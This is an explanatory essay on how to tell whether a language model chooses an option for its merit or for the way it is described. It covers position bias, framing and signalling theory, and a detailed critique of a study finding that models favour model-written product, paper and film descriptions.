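# How to tell whether a language model prefers an option or the way it is described

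## Choosing between items through their descriptions

Language models increasingly choose things on people's behalf. They recommend products, rank job applicants, pick papers for a literature review and select the software tools that other programs will call. In most of these cases the model reads only a description of the item, often written by an interested party, so its choice can reflect either the item or the wording. Telling which takes a well-designed experiment, and many claims about biased AI evaluators depend on how well a study separated the two.

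A shopper asks an assistant for a desk lamp, and the assistant finds two listings at the same price. One reads "LED desk lamp, 450 lumens, three brightness levels, two-year warranty." The other describes calm, even light for late evenings, then gives the same lumens, brightness levels and warranty. The assistant recommends the second. If the listings are for different lamps, the recommendation might be a good guess or a bad one, and a single choice isn't enough to tell. If both are for the same lamp, the wording or the order of the listings produced the choice, because nothing else differed.

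*Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reported that 54% of adults had used AI for at least one shopping task, although only 23% trusted it to handle the transaction. *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025) tested how models choose between two descriptions of the same product. The study took 109 products from an e-commerce site, had language models write a second description of each from its title and a list of its features, and asked models to recommend one of the two. The prompt, given in the preprint, *AI-AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024), told the model that a client wanted a decision, so it had to choose "even if the product being described is more or less functionally identical".

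A *decider* is a language model that chooses between options or recommends one of them. The *item* is the thing chosen (the lamp), and the *description* is the text the decider reads about it (the listing). A *presentation effect* is a change in the choice or score when the description changes but the item does not. A *substantive difference* is a difference between items that should matter under the stated criterion. If the shopper wants to read at night, a difference in brightness is substantive, but a difference in cable colour probably isn't. An *identical-item pair* is two descriptions of the same item, offered as if they were two options.

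### When the text is the item

Sometimes the options are themselves texts. A decider that scores or compares texts for quality is a *judge*, and AI developers use judges to grade more chatbot answers than human graders could handle. The writing can be part of what a judge is assessing. Editing a lamp's listing doesn't change the lamp, but making a muddled explanation of photosynthesis clearer improves the explanation, even if the facts stay the same.

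A model's preference for polished text can be a sign of error or of competence, depending on the criterion it was asked to apply. When a model judges which of two mathematical proofs is correct, for example, elegance is only a matter of presentation and should not affect its choice.

Laurito and colleagues rely on this distinction. They stress that their models had to choose between objects, not between the promotional texts, so a consistent preference for one style of text amounts to treating that style as evidence that the object is better. They concede that the distinction is less clear when models choose between scientific papers, rather than products, because the style of an abstract may be a fair sample of the style of the paper. The wording of the task also makes the distinction less clear. The prompt includes a question about which paper would be more appropriate for a literature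 review, but it ends with "Please select one of the abstracts below". A model that simply picked the better-written abstract would have followed that last instruction exactly.

### A model of the choice

Measuring how much the description contributed requires a scale on which merit and wording can be added together. The usual scale comes from the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, which Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Bradley and Terry formalised in 1952. Each option has a score, and the chance that one option beats another depends only on the difference between their scores. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) surveys extensions of the model, including a family that adds further terms to that difference. In sport, the standard added term is home advantage. For a language model that reads two options in sequence, the equivalent is the advantage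 of appearing first in the prompt.

With two options, three terms are enough:

log( p / (1 − p) ) = merit gap + description gap + position term

On the left, p is the probability that the decider picks option 1, and p / (1 − p) is the odds. The logarithm of the odds is zero for an even choice. When it is 1.0, the odds are about 2.7 to 1, a probability of 73%, and when it is 3.0, they are about 20 to 1, or 95%. The merit gap is how much better item 1 is than item 2, and the description gap is how much more attractive description 1 is than description 2. Either can be negative. The position term is positive if the decider tends to pick whichever option comes first and negative if it tends to pick the second.

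*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) fits a model of this family to the choices of language models acting as a "personal shopping assistant". The assistant saw eight listings at a time, and the researchers estimated separate terms for position, badges, price, rating, number of reviews and the product itself. In another experiment, they changed only one product's description, and its share of purchases rose by between 2.7 and 5.6 percentage points on average, depending on the language model. Because all the terms are on one scale, a researcher can convert one into another, for example by calculating the price rise that a better description would offset.

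The merit gap measures how strongly a particular decider responds to the difference between two items, so a decider that barely responds to battery life will have a small merit gap between a phone with a good battery and one with a bad battery. Many experiments run models at temperature zero, which removes most of the randomness from the output, so asking the same question twice mostly gives the same answer. In those experiments, a share of 82% means roughly that the option won in 82 of 100 different pairs, not necessarily that it had an 82% chance of winning any single pair.

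For example, suppose a decider values polished prose at 1.5, the better of two items leads by 1.0 on merit, and position has no effect.

| Pair offered | Merit gap | Description gap | Sum | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same item, polished against plain | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | polished text wins 82% |
| Better against worse item, equally written | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | better item wins 73% |
| Better item in plain prose against worse item in polished prose | 1.0 | −1.5 | −0.5 | better item wins 38% |
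| Much better item against worse item, equally written | 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 | much better item wins 95% |
| Much better item in plain prose against worse item in polished prose | 3.0 | −1.5 | 1.5 | much better item wins 82% |

With a merit gap of 1.0, giving the worse item the more polished description lowers the better item's share of choices from 73% to 38%, so the decider picks the worse item more often than not. With a merit gap of 3.0, the same polish lowers that share from 95% to 82%. When the items are identical, the decider picks the polished one 82% of the time in both cases, because there is no merit gap between them. A large share on identical items therefore shows that wording moves the decider when nothing else differs, but not how many real decisions would flip. Estimating that requires knowing how far apart competing items usually are in merit and which seller has the more polished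 text. If both sellers polish equally well, the description gap is zero, and if the better item has the better listing, polish helps it win (92% of the time at a merit gap of 1.0).

Tool selection shows the same dependence. In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) had two small OpenAI models choose between software tools based on their listings. Adding praise with no checkable claims to one listing raised that tool's share by about 43 points. But when the praised tool had the wrong coverage for the request, such as the wrong region or language, neither model ever picked it, with or without praise. When the tool instead fell short on a number, such that it was too small for the job, praise raised the smaller model's rate of picking it from 16% to 51%. Wang separated the results by type of shortcoming after seeing the data, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the preregistered 43-point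 result. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that praise changes a fixed number of decisions.

The additive model is a simplification, and it may be less accurate when one option is already a clear favorite. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, offered models a standard and a premium version of a product and added a sentence about the shopper's situation, such as a small reward recently earned. The sentence mattered most where the model had been close to indifferent without it. The formula predicts some of this, because a fixed shift in log-odds changes a probability most near 50%. But in the open models where Sun and colleagues could measure the shift, it shrank as the baseline choice became more certain. If descriptions behave like those sentences, which is uncertain, the last row of the table overstates how much polish affects a choice with a clear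 winner. Fang and colleagues also point out that no model in this family can represent a decider that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, because each model gives every option a single score.

### Position bias and order swapping

The third term needs separate treatment because it can be mistaken for the second. *Position bias* is a tendency to choose an option because of its position in the prompt. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) gave an early definition for model judges and reported that most of them favoured the first slot. Newer judges still vary. *BayesJudge* (2026) covers one that is close to neutral and another that strongly favours the second slot.

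Suppose the decider from the table also has a position term of 2.0 that favors whichever listing comes first. In the identical-item pair, where the description gap is 1.5, the polished listing wins 97% of the time if it always comes first (1.5 + 2.0 = 3.5) and 38% of the time if it always comes second (1.5 − 2.0 = −0.5). An experimenter who used only one order would report either a strong preference for the polished description or a mild preference against it. The standard precaution is to show every pair in both orders. *From Generation to Judgment* (2024) describes the common version for models used as judges, which is asking twice with the answers swapped and recording a tie if the verdicts disagree.

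Swapping the order treats both texts equally, but position bias still pulls the average of the two orders toward 50%. In the example, the average is 67%, but without position bias it would have been 82%. A decider that always picks the first option scores 50% on every pair, however strong its preference would otherwise have been. Scoring disagreements between the two orders as ties doesn't help, because counting a tie as half a win gives the same average.

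Laurito and colleagues illustrate the masking with simpler arithmetic. Suppose a decider takes the first option regardless of content in 80 of 100 trials, and in the other 20 chooses by content, picking the model-written text 90% of the time. If the order is balanced, the model-written text wins 40 of those 80 trials and 18 of the other 20. Its total is 58%, although the decider picks it 90% of the time when choosing by content. The first option wins 90 of the 100 trials, because it also wins half of the 20 in which the decider chooses by content, so a published first-option rate is not the share of trials decided by position. Laurito and colleagues showed every pair in both orders, and they acknowledge that some masking may remain in the averages.

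This calculation assumes that position alone determines the choice in a fixed share of trials, whatever the options are. The additive formula instead treats position as a constant advantage for one slot, which a large enough difference between the options can outweigh. Wang's results fit the additive formula better. One model picked the first slot 72 percentage points more often than the second when the listings were identical, but the gap vanished when a coverage limit determined the choice. However, when the praise was on a tool whose numeric limit was too small, the same model strongly favoured the second slot. Neither approach can explain this reversal, because a constant position term cannot change sign.

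Under either account, position bias pulls a share averaged over both orders towards 50% but never past it. A share above 50% is therefore still evidence that the decider really leans towards that text, and it usually understates the lean. Comparisons between deciders are less reliable, because the one with the smaller share may just have a stronger position bias.

Dropping the pairs in which the decider chose the same slot both times can overcorrect for position bias. If the two answers are independent draws, the odds among the remaining pairs are the square of the true odds, so the decider in the example would score 95% instead of 82%. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Žatuchin (2026) found that dropping these "position-decided" pairs from the Laurito experiments moved some shares by as much as 42 points. Žatuchin recommends recording the position in every trial and modeling the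 compression.

*DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of position from the description gap with a formula like the one above, but gives each judge its own position term. The separation works on the log-odds scale. In the example, the two orders give 3.5 and −0.5, and their mean, 1.5, is the description gap. The method can also work when no pair appears in both orders. If A is shown before B, B before C, and C before A, the gaps between the options cancel when the three log-odds are added, so the remainder comes from position.

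After accounting for position, researchers still have to separate an item's merit from its description, which requires deciding when wording is fair evidence about the item. They can describe the same item in two ways, or vary the description and the item's real merit in the same experiment. They can change only the author's name on a text, or compare how much a model favours its own answers with the known quality of those answers. To test the effect of style, they paraphrase texts, rewrite them in a common style, change one attribute at a time, or adjust for style in comparisons that people have already recorded. They also change the substance of a text and check whether the model's judgement changes.

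## When a description is fair evidence about the item

Changing a choice when only the wording changes isn't necessarily a mistake. Whether it is depends on what a sensible reader could have learned from the wording. Economists and psychologists argued for decades about this question in human choices, and most of what they worked out also applies to language models.

### Description invariance

Under the strict traditional standard, called *description invariance*, equivalent descriptions of an option should lead to the same choice. In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986), Tversky and Kahneman considered this so basic that theorists usually assume it without stating it. They credited Arrow (1982) with the same principle, which he called extensionality. A theory that represents a gamble as a list of payoffs and probabilities already assumes invariance, because the list leaves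 out the wording.

People readily make different choices when the same facts are described differently. In a study of lung cancer treatments that Tversky and Kahneman review, respondents chose between surgery and radiation. Some read how many patients out of 100 would survive treatment, the first year and five years, and others read the same statistics as numbers of deaths. In the first group 18% preferred radiation, compared with 44% in the second. The effect was no smaller among experienced physicians than among clinic patients.

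The best-known case comes from Tversky and Kahneman's *The framing of decisions and the psychology of choice* (1981). A disease will kill 600 people unless the government acts. One programme saves 200 of them for certain, and the other has a one-third chance of saving everybody but otherwise saves nobody. Most people choose the certain option when the outcomes are described as lives saved, but most choose the gamble when the same outcomes are described as deaths.

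Such inconsistency can cost money. In a problem with two simultaneous bets, 73% of respondents picked a combination that amounted to a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Another available combination offered a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750. When respondents saw the combined figures, they always chose the better option. Tversky and Kahneman point out that a chooser who translated every problem into one standard form before evaluating it would never make this mistake. Researchers who rewrite all the texts in a common style before showing them to a model are trying to do that translation for the model.

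### What the choice of words gives away

The two versions of the cancer problem are logically equivalent, since neither can be true without the other. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, argued that logical equivalence is the wrong test. A patient hears somebody say that 80% survive, and that person could have said that 20% die. If speakers choose between the two phrasings partly on grounds that matter to the decision, the phrasing is evidence about the item, and ignoring it would be irrational. Sher and McKenzie therefore require *information equivalence*, which means that the decider can't infer anything relevant to the decision from the choice of wording.

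In *Framing effects and rationality*, Sher and McKenzie describe one of their experiments, in which participants rolled a die six times and then reported the outcome. Some had a die with five white sides and one black, and others had one with five black sides and one white. The experimenters had secretly weighted the dice, so the results were often unexpected. When the rolls came out three black and three white, 83% of participants whose die had one black side described the outcome by the number of blacks, compared with only 36% of those whose die had five. People tended to mention whichever colour had come up more often than they expected.

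A listener can use this to infer the rare colour from the speaker's wording. Suppose she hasn't seen the die and thinks black is equally likely to be the rare colour or the common one. If she hears "black three times out of six", the probability that black is the rare colour becomes 0.83 / (0.83 + 0.36), or about 70%. If she hears "white three times out of six", it becomes 0.17 / (0.17 + 0.64), or about 21%. The two reports are logically equivalent, but they should leave her with quite different beliefs about the die.

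Another of their experiments is closer to product choice. Participants read about a research team that was either superb or hopeless, with the same proportion of successful projects either way, and then described the team to a supervisor. They were much more likely to quote the success rate, rather than the failure rate, when the team was superb. A flattering phrase can therefore work as an implicit recommendation, and a listener is right to give it some weight.

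It is less clear how far this justifies the classic results. Sher and McKenzie claim that leaked information justifies the direction of the usual shift, but this doesn't explain its size. The physicians' results also fit the account poorly, because physicians presumably knew more about typical survival rates than clinic patients did and had less to learn from the phrasing. The evidence for the disease problem is preliminary. Of the people who preferred the certain option, 81% described that option in terms of lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble.

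More recent work supports the idea that listeners are drawing inferences, and also shows how those inferences can go wrong. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, gave people a report that girls do as well as boys at maths, or the same report with the groups swapped. This wording implies that the second group is the standard. Readers were more likely to conclude that boys are naturally better when boys came second. Across two experiments with 1,593 participants, those who scored higher on a separate test of picking up implied meaning were more likely to favour the second group. They may have been right about what the writer assumed, but that assumption is poor evidence about mathematical ability, particularly when the report found that the groups performed equally.

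Judging an item by its description therefore involves two inferences that need checking, one from the wording to the writer and one from the writer to the item. A well-written listing for a lamp may be good evidence that the seller is careful, but a decider would have to know separately whether careful sellers stock better lamps.

Another gap in the case for invariance is that it assumes complete preferences, as McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) observe in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*. A chooser with complete preferences either ranks any two options or is exactly indifferent between them. Real preferences are often vaguer. Someone may value a hat at somewhere between $10 and $20, with no precise figure in mind, and if the wording decides whether she pays $15 for it, neither buying nor declining was wrong. An identical-item pair is an extreme case, because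 the shopper gets the same lamp either way. A decider that must choose has to break the tie somehow, and breaking it by style doesn't harm the shopper. The rule becomes a problem if the decider also uses it where the lamps differ, or if sellers who write plainly lose sales because of it.

### Signalling, and what happened when writing became cheap

Wording gives information only when different speakers, or the same speaker in different circumstances, would word things differently. In economics, Spence's 1973 theory of *signalling* explains one source of such differences. An action can be evidence of ability if it is easier for able people. Writing a careful application takes time and attention, so if good candidates found this easier or more worthwhile, employers could learn something from a careful application even if it contained no new facts.

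The arithmetic is the same as for the die. Suppose half of all applicants are good, and that 60% of the good ones and 20% of the others write a tailored letter. A tailored letter then raises the probability that its author is good from 50% to 75%. Now suppose AI makes tailoring almost effortless, and the proportions become 90% and 85%. The same letter then raises the probability only to 51%, so it is hardly evidence that the applicant is good, even though it reads as well as before.

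*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) measured a change of this kind on Freelancer.com, a marketplace where employers post short jobs and freelancers reply with a price and a written proposal. The study took about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024, which drew 2.7 million applications, and split them at the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. A language model graded all of the earlier proposals and about 39% of the later ones on nine criteria. Five criteria, which counted double, covered how well the proposal was tailored to the job, such as whether the applicant seemed to have read the post. The other four covered general qualities such as clear English and a professional tone. On a small sample, the model's grades matched a human reader's at least as closely as two human readers' grades matched each other.

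Before ChatGPT, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher improved the applicant's chances as much as a price cut of about $26, on jobs where bids ran from $30 to $250. By the last four months of the data the figure was about $15. Employers had good reason to lose interest:

| | Before ChatGPT | March to July 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Price cut equivalent to a one-standard-deviation better proposal | $26 | $15 |
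| Average score, out of 18 | 5.2 | 7.5 (11.9 with the platform's AI writing tool) |
| Spread of scores (standard deviation) | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| Change in the chance of a five-star completed job, per three points of score | about +5 percentage points | about 0 |

The completion figures cover only applicants who got the job, and the later sample has only 1,659 jobs. The evidence on effort supports the same conclusion. Before ChatGPT, a given freelancer's proposals scored higher when she spent longer on them. Among proposals from the platform's AI tool, those with higher scores tended to have taken less time.

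When Galdin and Silbert split the earlier scores into their two parts, they found that employers had valued tailoring, while generic polish had no statistically detectable effect on hiring. After AI, the spread of scores grew, so the proposals hadn't all become alike. Employers could still tell a tailored proposal from a generic one, but the difference no longer predicted who would do the job well.

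The most quoted result comes from a simulation in which the market becomes less meritocratic, with freelancers in the top fifth of ability hired 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Galdin and Silbert fitted a model of the market to data from before ChatGPT and then removed written signals altogether, whereas in the real market a good proposal was still worth $15. They also caution that the before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of signalling from everything else that changed. For example, the average number of applications per job rose from 29 to 63.

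All of these choosers were human, and they adjusted within months. A language model may be slower. If it learned from older text that careful writing accompanies competence, it could keep favoring careful writing after the connection has weakened. This is a conjecture, but if it is right, the same habit could have been sound in 2021 and mistaken in 2024. An experiment on the model alone can measure the habit, but to judge whether it is a mistake, a researcher also needs to know who writes the descriptions and how well their style indicates the quality of what they are selling.

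### Holding the information fixed

Experimenters face a version of this problem whenever they vary a description and want to attribute the effect to one feature of it. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, studied it in surveys about imaginary scenarios. Political scientists might tell half of their respondents that a country is a democracy, then ask all of them whether they would support attacking it. But Dafoe and colleagues found that the label also changes where respondents think the country is. If the label lowers support, the reason could be either that the country is a democracy or where respondents assume it is.

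Two listings describe a desk lamp, but only one adds that it is "ideal for late evenings", and the model prefers that one. The experimenter may call this a preference for evocative prose, but the phrase could also suggest a warmer light, which might matter to a shopper who reads at night. Stating the colour temperature in both listings would address that difference. In surveys, however, Dafoe and colleagues found that background details of this kind correct beliefs about the details themselves and anything closely correlated with them, but leave other beliefs unbalanced. The model might still infer, for example, that one seller is more conscientious.

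A more thorough remedy is to build a natural experiment into the scenario by telling respondents that chance, or something like it, determined the feature under study. For the lamps, the prompt could explain that one copywriter wrote both listings from the same specification sheet and that a coin toss decided which lamp got which listing. The wording then gives no information about either lamp. Dafoe and colleagues warn that this approach has its own complications, and it is also uncertain whether a model will treat the story as true and use it. Laurito and colleagues' prompt doesn't go this far, because it only allows for the possibility that the products are the same.

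Equal average beliefs may not be enough either. In a paired hiring audit, researchers send employers applications with matching qualifications from members of two groups and compare the responses. Neumark's *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies* takes up Heckman and Siegelman's 1993 objection that an audit can find discrimination where there is none, or miss it where it exists, if unseen qualities vary more in one group than in the other.

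Suppose an employer's chance of calling an applicant equals the chance that the applicant's true quality exceeds 60. Two applicants from different groups have CVs that suggest a quality of 50, but the uncertainty around that figure has a standard deviation of 10 for the first group and 20 for the second. The first applicant gets a call 16% of the time and the second 31%, because when the estimate is below 60, a wider spread makes a true quality above 60 more likely. If both CVs instead suggest 70, the figures become 84% and 69%, so the advantage reverses even though the employer applies the same standard throughout and prefers neither group.

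A detailed specification leaves less uncertainty about a product's quality than an atmospheric description does. A model that shortlists every product likely to meet a high standard could therefore favour atmospheric descriptions of mediocre products and detailed descriptions of good ones. A researcher who tested only mediocre products would then report a preference for atmospheric descriptions that reverses for good products. Forced choices between two options are less affected by this problem, because each option is equally likely to be the better one when their average quality is equal and the uncertainty is symmetrical. But a model that prioritises avoiding bad products will still prefer the detailed description.

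Neumark also varies the qualifications. In the example, moving from the weaker CV to the stronger one adds 68 points to one group's callback rate and 38 to the other's, and the smaller increase shows which group has the wider spread. The calculation requires that a given qualification be worth the same in both groups. This is a reason to test deciders with each style of description on items of several known levels of merit.

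### Three questions for any study

If the item and the information about it stayed the same, and style was not a legitimate cue, a presentation effect is good evidence that the model chose on a mistaken basis. A study can fail to meet any one of these conditions.

The item is fixed if both texts describe the same lamp. A judge who compares a person's essay with a model's essay is comparing two different items, and one may be better.

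One test is whether the descriptions give the same information, including both the stated facts and whatever a reader could reasonably infer from the wording. A rewrite that drops the warranty fails because it changes the facts, though researchers can repair some imperfect rewrites. The uncheckable praise in Wang's tool listings didn't change the facts, but whether it changed what a reader could infer depends on who writes such praise. If sellers of bad tools can add it as easily as sellers of good ones, and do so as often, readers should give it no weight.

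Whether a description's style is fair evidence about the item depends on the criterion the prompt gave the model. A cover letter is a sample of a copywriter's work, but it is indirect evidence at best of an electrician's skill, and its value there depends on how applicants currently produce their letters. Human choices can serve as a benchmark only if the people making them take current practice into account.

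## Choices between two descriptions of the same item

Laurito and colleagues showed language models pairs of descriptions of the same product, one written by GPT-4 and one by a person. The models recommended the product with GPT-4's description 89% of the time, while people given the same kind of choice picked it 36% of the time. Laurito and colleagues concluded that language models may discriminate against humans as a class. Whether that follows depends on how they produced the descriptions and on what we can infer from the 36% figure.

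### How the experiment worked

Besides the 109 products, the study used the abstracts of 100 scientific papers and Wikipedia plot summaries of 250 films. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B each wrote a competing text for every item. Each model then acted as the chooser for the texts of all five, which gives 25 combinations of writer and chooser for each kind of item.

Laurito and colleagues gave the writing models different source material for each kind of item. For a product, the model got the title and a list of features, which GPT-4 had extracted from the human description without its prose. The code repository explains that they had tried simpler methods. When a model worked from the title alone, its features didn't match those in the human text, and a model that read the whole human description might have copied its style. For a paper, the model got everything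 except the abstract, along with a target length, because without one the model abstracts were two to three times as long as the originals. For a film, it got only the title and the year.

The choosing model then read the human text and the model text together, with no indication of who had written either. For products and films, it had to recommend one to buy. For papers, it had to choose only one to include in a literature review.

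Laurito and colleagues let the model reply in free text, then passed the reply back in a separate query to get the number of the chosen option, or a null value if the reply made no clear choice. They counted nulls as invalid and excluded them from the percentages. They tolerated invalid rates of up to about 30% and treated rates above 50% as a reason to change the prompt. Most models rarely failed to choose between products, but GPT-3.5 gave no clear choice in 44 of 220 trials with GPT-4's descriptions.

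Dropping these answers can distort the results. A reply such as "these are the same product" is true, but it is excluded. Žatuchin, who rebuilt the results from the counts in the public repository, found three runs in which GPT-3.5 judged GPT-4's film summaries. GPT-4's summaries won 54% of the time in the run with 22 invalid answers, 66% in the run with 94, and 70% in the run with 142, which is the run behind the published figure. Counting each invalid answer as half a win for each side reduces the gap between the lowest and highest runs from 16 points to about 10, so the missing answers explain only part of it. This combination was the least stable, and the median spread across combinations with several runs in the repository is about one point.

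### What people and models chose

Laurito and colleagues recruited 13 research assistants through an online job board, six for each kind of item, and had them compare the human texts with those by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The assistants didn't know who had written what, and they could say they had no preference.

| Items | Writer of the model text | People chose it | Models chose it | Gap in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
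| Products | GPT-4 | 36% | 89% | 53 |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% | 37 |
| Papers | GPT-4 | 61% | 78% | 17 |
| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% | 11 |
| Films | GPT-4 | 58% | 70% | 12 |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% | −1 |

The gap in the table is very large for products and moderate for papers and films, but it disappears with GPT-3.5's film summaries. Laurito and colleagues count as bias only the amount by which the models' rate exceeds the human rate, so by their definition the last row shows no bias.

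On the log-odds scale of the additive model, 89% is a description gap of about 2.1. To be chosen half the time, a rival product with a human-written listing would need a merit advantage of the same size, enough to win 89% of the time if the two listings were equally well written. The experiment can't show how often real rivals differ by that much, because the 89% only measures how models choose when merit is equal.

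### Whether the two texts gave the same information

Using the same item in both texts doesn't guarantee information equivalence, and the three kinds of item fall short of it in different ways.

The product descriptions come closest to giving the same facts in different words. The model wrote from a list of key features that GPT-4 had picked out of the human description, so its text should contain few true facts that the human text lacks. But GPT-4 may have left out drawbacks, and the writing model was free to embellish. In their preprint, Laurito and colleagues first used a prompt that asked for an advertising description and said "Make it attractive to buyers". The resulting texts tended to overstate, so they tried a second prompt that asked only for a product listing and didn't include the title. Averaged over the eight models that chose between descriptions, GPT-4's descriptions won 83%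 of the time with either prompt, while GPT-3.5's dropped from roughly 66% to 61%. Asking for sales talk seems to have helped GPT-3.5 a little, but it can't explain GPT-4's lead. Sales talk itself still could, if GPT-4 writes it without being asked.

In the papers experiment, the human author and the model could both draw on the full text, but they may have reported different results. The choosing model was instructed to decide "based on the content of their abstracts", so if the model-written abstract stated more of the findings, choosing it was a sensible way to follow that instruction. In the preprint, Laurito and colleagues called this experiment inconclusive because models might write better abstracts. In the published version, they treat all three experiments as evidence of bias. But the rate at which humans chose GPT-4's abstracts was nearly the same in both versions (60% and 61%),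 so the preprint's more cautious reading still seems better.

The film summaries are the weakest case. The model wrote its summaries from memory, and although every film came out before 2013, a model given only a title and a year can still invent a lot when the film is obscure. Wikipedia's plot summaries also usually give away the ending, while a summary written from memory might read more like the back of a DVD case. A shopper's assistant could reasonably prefer the one that doesn't spoil the film. Because the summaries differ in style, accuracy and completeness all at once, a preference for the model's summary is weak evidence of a preference for its wording.

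### Whether people set the limit on quality

Laurito and colleagues use human choices to account for differences like these. If a model's text really is clearer or more informative, they argue, people should prefer it too. The rate at which people choose that text is then a plausible upper limit on how far quality can explain a model's preference, and anything above it is probably bias.

This assumes that people notice every good reason to prefer a text and act on those reasons as consistently as models do. The second assumption can easily fail. A person with exactly the models' taste in abstracts might find both texts acceptable in six pairs out of ten, choose at random in those, and choose as the models do in the rest. The models chose GPT-4's abstracts 78% of the time, so this person would choose them 0.4 × 78% + 0.6 × 50% of the time, or 61%, which matches the research assistants' rate.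 For films, the same calculation turns the models' 70% into 58%, which also matches. A gap of 12 or 17 points can therefore come from a difference in decisiveness, with no difference in taste, although the calculation doesn't show that the assistants guessed this often, and six pairs in ten is a lot.

The assistants chose GPT-4's product descriptions 36% of the time, so they preferred the human ones. Guessing can't explain this, because it moves a rate towards 50% but never past it. The assistants may have disliked GPT-4's style for bad reasons. In that case the fair benchmark might be 50%, and the models' excess over it would be 39 points instead of 53, which is still large.

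The other assumption, that people notice every good reason, would be wrong if models notice good reasons that people miss. The preprint concedes that models may be "'superhuman' shoppers". This could be true for papers. For products, it is hard to see what a better shopper would notice, since the model's description came from facts in the human one. The model could be responding to clearer organisation, which helps a reader but isn't a reason to think that the product works better.

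The size of the human sample matters more for papers and films than for products. Six people judged each kind of item, and although they made hundreds of choices in total, each person's choices reflect their own taste. If individual rates vary with a standard deviation of 15 points, which is a guess, the average of six people has a standard error of about 6 points however many pairs they judge, and a 95% interval of roughly 16 points either way. A gap of 53 points is much larger than that, the 17-point gap on GPT-4's abstracts is barely larger, and the other gaps on papers and films are smaller.

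In the preprint, Laurito and colleagues also calculated the human and model rates differently. They kept "no preference" answers in the human total but dropped invalid answers from the models' total. For GPT-4's abstracts, the human assistants chose the model's text 167 times and the human text 88 times, and had no preference 24 times. They therefore chose the model's text in 60% of all answers, or 65% if ties are excluded. For GPT-3.5's abstracts, excluding ties raises the rate from 46% to 53%. The published rates for papers are close to the preprint's, so they probably include ties too. If so, excluding ties would narrow the gaps between humans and models by five to eight points. The product rates would change less, from 29% to 34% for GPT-3.5's descriptions and from 28% to 30% for GPT-4's.

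In *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, a letter to the journal that published the study, Yu (2025) suggested that some of the effect might reflect real differences in quality. Models write fluent, concise and coherent text, and amateur human writing may look less polished even when the content is the same. Yu recommended adding texts written by human experts or controlling for prose quality.

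In *Reply to Yu et al* (2025), Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues answered that experts had already written most of the human texts, since online sellers often hire professional copywriters and researchers put a lot of effort into their abstracts. That is plausible, but they didn't measure it. A better answer to Yu, at least for products, is that the assistants preferred the human descriptions, so any lack of polish didn't put people off.

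Yu also raised the harder question of whether the preferences of models trained to communicate effectively might reflect efficiency instead of prejudice. Kulveit and colleagues reply that "effective" has to mean effective for somebody. If it means effective for human readers, the gap shows that the models don't share that standard. If it means effective for other models, the claim becomes that models are better than people at writing for models, which is close to the risk the study set out to investigate. This reply seems right for products, but for abstracts it depends on the human benchmark, where there is less evidence.

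*LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026) provides a little evidence on how human readers choose between abstracts. For each paper they judged, 69 people with a background in machine learning saw three abstracts. The papers predated ChatGPT's release. The first abstract was the original. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, wrote the second from the full paper and produced the third by editing the original. Overall, readers chose the edited abstract 45% of the time and each of the others 27–28% of the time.

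Nearly all of that preference came from readers who knew which abstract was which. These readers chose the edited version 55% of the time. Readers who didn't know showed no significant preference and couldn't identify the authorship better than chance. They recognised three of the 33 fully generated abstracts they tried to classify. So the 45% reflects people's opinions of AI editing at least as much as their opinions of the text.

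The blind group is the right comparison for the research assistants, who chose GPT-4's abstracts 61% of the time and GPT-3.5's 49% of the time. Both studies suggest that people have no strong preference for model-written abstracts when they don't know who wrote them. However, the blind group had only 33 readers, and a much weaker model than GPT-4 wrote the abstracts they read. Akpinar and colleagues didn't ask any language model to choose, but their edited abstracts would make a good test for one. The editing model started from the content of the original, so the two versions should differ less in what they report than Laurito and colleagues' pairs do.

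### Model prose in general, or a model's own

The preprint's title said that models favour "their own generated content", which could mean that models prefer model-written text whichever model wrote it, or that each model prefers its own. In the first case, a seller needs only one model-friendly listing for every shopping assistant, but in the second, a listing tuned for one assistant could do badly with the others.

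Laurito and colleagues didn't set out to isolate the effect of authorship, and their design makes that hard to do. They modelled it on hiring audits such as Carlsson and Rooth's 2007 study, in which Swedish employers received identical applications under Swedish-sounding or Arab-sounding names. But they gave no names and changed the whole text, so any regular difference between human and model prose could explain the models' choices. They acknowledge that some human texts may carry traces of the writer's class, race or nationality, and that models may mark those texts down, which would make the apparent bias against humans partly a social bias.

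Yu pointed out that the models might be reacting to surface regularities of style rather than to authorship. Kulveit and colleagues largely accept this. They find identity a useful frame for the design and its implications, but they also accept describing the result as a halo effect, in which an AI-like style leads a model to judge the product more favorably. They still consider this a mistake by the model.

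The grid of five writers and five choosers does allow a test of the narrower claim that models favour their own descriptions. In the preprint, GPT-4 chose its own product descriptions over the human ones 88% of the time, but GPT-3.5 chose those same descriptions 89% of the time, and Mixtral 95%. Since the other choosers also preferred GPT-4's descriptions, and GPT-4 chose them no more often than the others did, its 88% is not evidence of favouritism.

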